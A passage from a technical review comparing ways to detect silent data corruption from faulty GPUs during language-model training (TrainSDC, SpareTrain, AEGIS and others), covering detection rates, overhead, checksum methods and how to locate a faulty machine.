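| ATTNChecker | 7.65% / 36.7% | 0.0175 | 0.107 | 0.0210 | 0.126 |
| LLMFT | 13.5% / 5.62% | 0.0168 | 0.0943 | 0.0217 | 0.105 |
| Update-size detector | 12.1% / 11.2% | 0.0108 | 0.0054 | 0.0139 | 0.0038 |
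| TrainSDC | 1.65% / 6.76% | −0.00004 | 0.0006 | 0.000004 | 0.0006 |

In Llama, ATTNChecker reduced the largest loss spike caused by small faults from 0.123 to 0.037 but did not change the final loss. It covers only attention, so errors elsewhere, especially in gradients, could still cause lasting damage. The update-size detector worked better on large faults than on small ones, as expected, because it looks for large jumps. It removed less than half of the damage from small faults, although it had removed all of the damage in its developers' own test.

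The detector's overhead also rose from about 1% to between 11% and 12%, which may be because the training steps were shorter. Measuring the updates takes about the same time per step regardless of how much data the step processes. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model of Altenbernd and colleagues, it took 0.07 seconds of an 11.7-second step, which was long because a single GPU processed 512 examples. In the later test, each GPU processed only eight. With so little data per GPU, a step could plausibly take 0.6 seconds for a one-billion-parameter model, and an extra 0.07 seconds would be 12% of that. If this explanation is right, the lower figure is the better guide for training with large batches, though on a large cluster each GPU may still process little data per step.

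The table favours TrainSDC in one respect, because Xia and colleagues developed it on faults like those in the test and adapted the other methods themselves. For instance, they used LLMFT's detector without training it on the new setting.

### What TrainSDC catches and misses

TrainSDC has three parts. The first computes the queries and keys twice and compares compact fingerprints of the results, because softmax makes errors in them undetectable by any later check. The second, the residual monitor, measures how much each attention or MLP output changes the size of the running total between layers, and compares each GPU's measurement with the median of the others. It covers only four layers of each model. If either check flags an error, TrainSDC discards the gradients and repeats the whole step. The third part is the loss scaling described earlier, which protects gradients but does not detect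 errors.

The repeated computation caught every fault injected into the queries and keys. The residual monitor did much worse on small faults:

| Forward check | Corrupted elements | Detected, Llama | Detected, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual monitor alone | 10 | 17 of 48 (35%) | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| Residual monitor alone | 100,000 | 41 of 48 (85%) | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Both forward checks, full run | 10 | 175 of 403 (43%) | 165 of 403 (41%) |
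| Both forward checks, full run | 1,000 | 338 of 403 (84%) | 279 of 403 (69%) |
| Both forward checks, full run | 100,000 | 348 of 403 (86%) | 316 of 403 (78%) |

Together, the two checks raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. Lowering the threshold would not fix the monitor. At the most sensitive setting, it still caught only seven small faults in Qwen and raised false alarms in 8.5% of fault-free steps. In Llama, that setting caught all 48 but raised false alarms in 16.5% of fault-free steps. Those 48 tests replayed saved training states, so any fault injected into a state that already triggered the alarm without a fault would count as detected.

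The detection rates also depend on where the injector placed its faults. Of the 466 small faults that went undetected in the two full runs, 106 were in the outputs of the MLP's three matrix products, which make up a large share of a Transformer's arithmetic. Random transient faults would hit these products more often than a normalization layer, so the detection rate for real faults could differ considerably from 43% or 41%.

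TrainSDC missed more than half of the small forward faults but still kept the final loss almost exactly at its normal value. The missed faults evidently did little lasting harm, and loss scaling handled most of the rest.

The reason scaling works so well is less clear. As shown earlier, it gives no protection against flips in the top exponent bit, and with four random flips in each of ten 16-bit numbers, about 94% of injections include at least one such flip. Perhaps scaling makes these errors overflow to infinity, and the training software then skips the step. In that case, scaling would act partly as an overflow detector that needs little computation, and counting the skipped steps with and without scaling would show how much of the benefit comes from skipping them.

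### Running every operation twice

Duplicate execution computes each operation twice and compares the results, which removes the need to guess which component matters. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach but reuses computation that the training program already repeats. Activation checkpointing repeats forward operations anyway, so the software only has to compare the two outputs. SpareTrain schedules most of the remaining duplicates for when a GPU would otherwise wait for data from other devices.

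This method slowed training by 3% to 14% on three large language models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and its throughput was 12% to 35% higher than that of plain duplication. Park and colleagues say it detects all silent corruption, but this holds only if the two executions do not produce the same error.

A transient fault almost never causes the same error in both executions, but a stuck wire can. If both executions run on the same faulty circuit with the same inputs, the wrong results match and the comparison passes. TrainSDC's check on queries and keys has the same limitation, and Xia and colleagues state that it assumes transient faults. Running the second copy on another GPU would solve the problem but would require extra communication.

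Checksums offer a different solution, because they compare two different calculations. If **1** is a column of ones, then

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

The left side adds up each row of the product AB, and the right side gets the same totals by multiplying A by the row sums of B. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), and B the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). The product has the rows (4, 7) and (5, 0), with sums of 11 and 5. The row sums of B are 3 and 4, and multiplying A by them also gives 11 and 5. If a fault turns the 7 into 71, the first row of the product adds up to 75 instead of 11, and the totals don't match even if the same fault occurs every time the product is computed.

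The two sides add numbers in different orders, so rounding in bfloat16 makes their results differ slightly even on healthy hardware. A small error can't be distinguished from these differences.

### AEGIS in production

AEGIS, the ByteDance detector that Lei and colleagues describe, reduces the rounding problem by using the 32-bit sums that a GPU's matrix units hold before they round the result to bfloat16. The researchers tested this by injecting errors scaled to each operation's typical checksum difference. When the errors equaled that difference, 32-bit checksums detected 98% of faults and bfloat16 checksums detected none. The bfloat16 checksums detected all faults only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

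For attention, AEGIS uses a property of softmax. Each row of the matrix P of attention weights sums to 1, so P**1** = **1**. The backward pass computes the gradient of the values as dV = PᵀdO, where dO is the gradient of the attention output. Therefore

**1**ᵀdV = (P**1**)ᵀdO = **1**ᵀdO

and the column sums of dV and dO must agree. This one cheap comparison also catches many errors in the attention scores, since a mismatch between the forward pass and the backward pass stops the rows of P from summing to 1. It doesn't catch a wrong key that both passes read, so the products that compute the keys need their own check.

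AEGIS also compares fingerprints of operations that training repeats anyway, as SpareTrain does. When a checksum doesn't match, AEGIS saves the few rows and columns involved, repeats that part of the calculation while the GPU is waiting for other devices, and reports corruption only if the results are not bit-for-bit identical.

The average slowdown was 2.35% with every check running all the time, and 1.61% without full coverage of weight-gradient products. If weight-gradient faults are as mild as Tyagi and colleagues found, those products are the obvious place to reduce checking. But if BP₄ or BP₉ computes weight gradients, this would leave dangerous faults unchecked. In production, AEGIS ran its checksums on only a sample of operations, which reduced the slowdown to 0.86%.

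Comparing repeated operations found 12 of the 18 production incidents, and checksums, including warnings about unusual values, found the other six. AEGIS missed one faulty GPU whose errors occurred outside the main Transformer layers, but other tests found it. The confirmed reports are reliable, although a software bug that wrote to the wrong memory once produced the same kind of mismatch.

The separate warnings about unusual values are less certain. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults and six from one GPU whose fault nobody could reproduce. Three came from different GPUs during warm-up and were probably false alarms.

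Lei and colleagues also ran AEGIS on eight machines with known faults, training ten times on each. It detected all eight, though no single check within it did so alone, while the vendor's diagnostic tests detected two. With only eight machines, the result is still compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 69%. AEGIS probably first exposed some of these machines, which would bias the sample in its favour. All eight had also passed offline tests before entering the cluster, which puts the vendor's tools at a disadvantage.

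Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to 5 in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of faulty GPUs. That is plausible, but a split at least this uneven would happen about 10% of the time even if incidents occurred independently at a constant rate.

### Detectors tuned on the faults they face

AEGIS is the only one of these methods with evidence from real defects at scale. Altenbernd and colleagues set their detector's sensitivity using faults in backward kernels at bit positions 9 to 12, then tested it on the two most sensitive of those kernels at positions 11 and 12. Xia and colleagues chose the monitor's threshold using the same kind of random four-bit corruption as in their final test. A good result under these conditions shows that a detector recognises one kind of fault, but it may be a poor guide to how well the detector recognises others,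 as the update-size detector's weaker performance on small faults in the common test illustrates.

A fairer test would fix every threshold before injecting faults of a different kind, such as the patterns that Tyagi and colleagues collected from simulated hardware. It should also include faults in the forward pass, in optimizer state and in operations other than matrix multiplication.

Both groups also switched injection off while the software repeated a suspicious step, so recovery always succeeded. If a defective GPU has an independent probability r of making a harmful error in each step, the repeat also fails with probability r. This hardly matters at r = 0.01, but at r = 0.5 half of the repeats fail, and at r = 1 the software can repeat the step forever. Altenbernd and colleagues acknowledge that a device with frequent faults would have to be replaced.

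### When protection pays for itself

In the experiments of Altenbernd and colleagues, each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps, which allows a rough estimate of when detection is worthwhile. A detector that slows training by 1% saves time on average only if a harmful fault occurs at least once every 3,000 to 4,000 steps. Google's published rate for Gemini 2.5 was about one corrupted step in 6,700. At that rate, undetected faults would waste around 0.5% of training, which is less than the 1% the detector adds. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, where the detector added only 0.6%, the time added and the time saved would be about equal.

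But the average is estimated from finite errors of moderate size. Real faults vary more widely, and the main reason for detection is to catch the few that ruin a run. Preventing the loss of a week of work on 10,000 GPUs can justify a great deal of checking. The best checks to start with add almost no computation, such as testing the loss and gradient norm and comparing the results of operations that the program already repeats. Checksums on forward and input-gradient products come next. Duplicating everything makes sense mainly when a developer needs strong assurance about a particular run.

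Because every incident that AEGIS found recurred on the same GPU, locating the faulty device is more useful than repairing one step. Checks inside each GPU identify it directly, but a bad loss or an oversized update measured after gradient aggregation doesn't show which GPU caused it. For these cases, Wan and colleagues use a two-stage replay. With 24 machines, engineers first rerun the job on six groups of four consecutive machines, then on six new groups formed by taking every sixth machine. If machine 13 is faulty, the group with machines 12 to 15 fails in the first stage and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails in the second. Machine 13 is the only machine in both groups.

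Only 1.23% of failures in 19 large training jobs needed this procedure. It assumes that a single machine is at fault and that the error reappears in both replays. A fault that shows up in only one replay out of ten will appear in both just 1% of the time.
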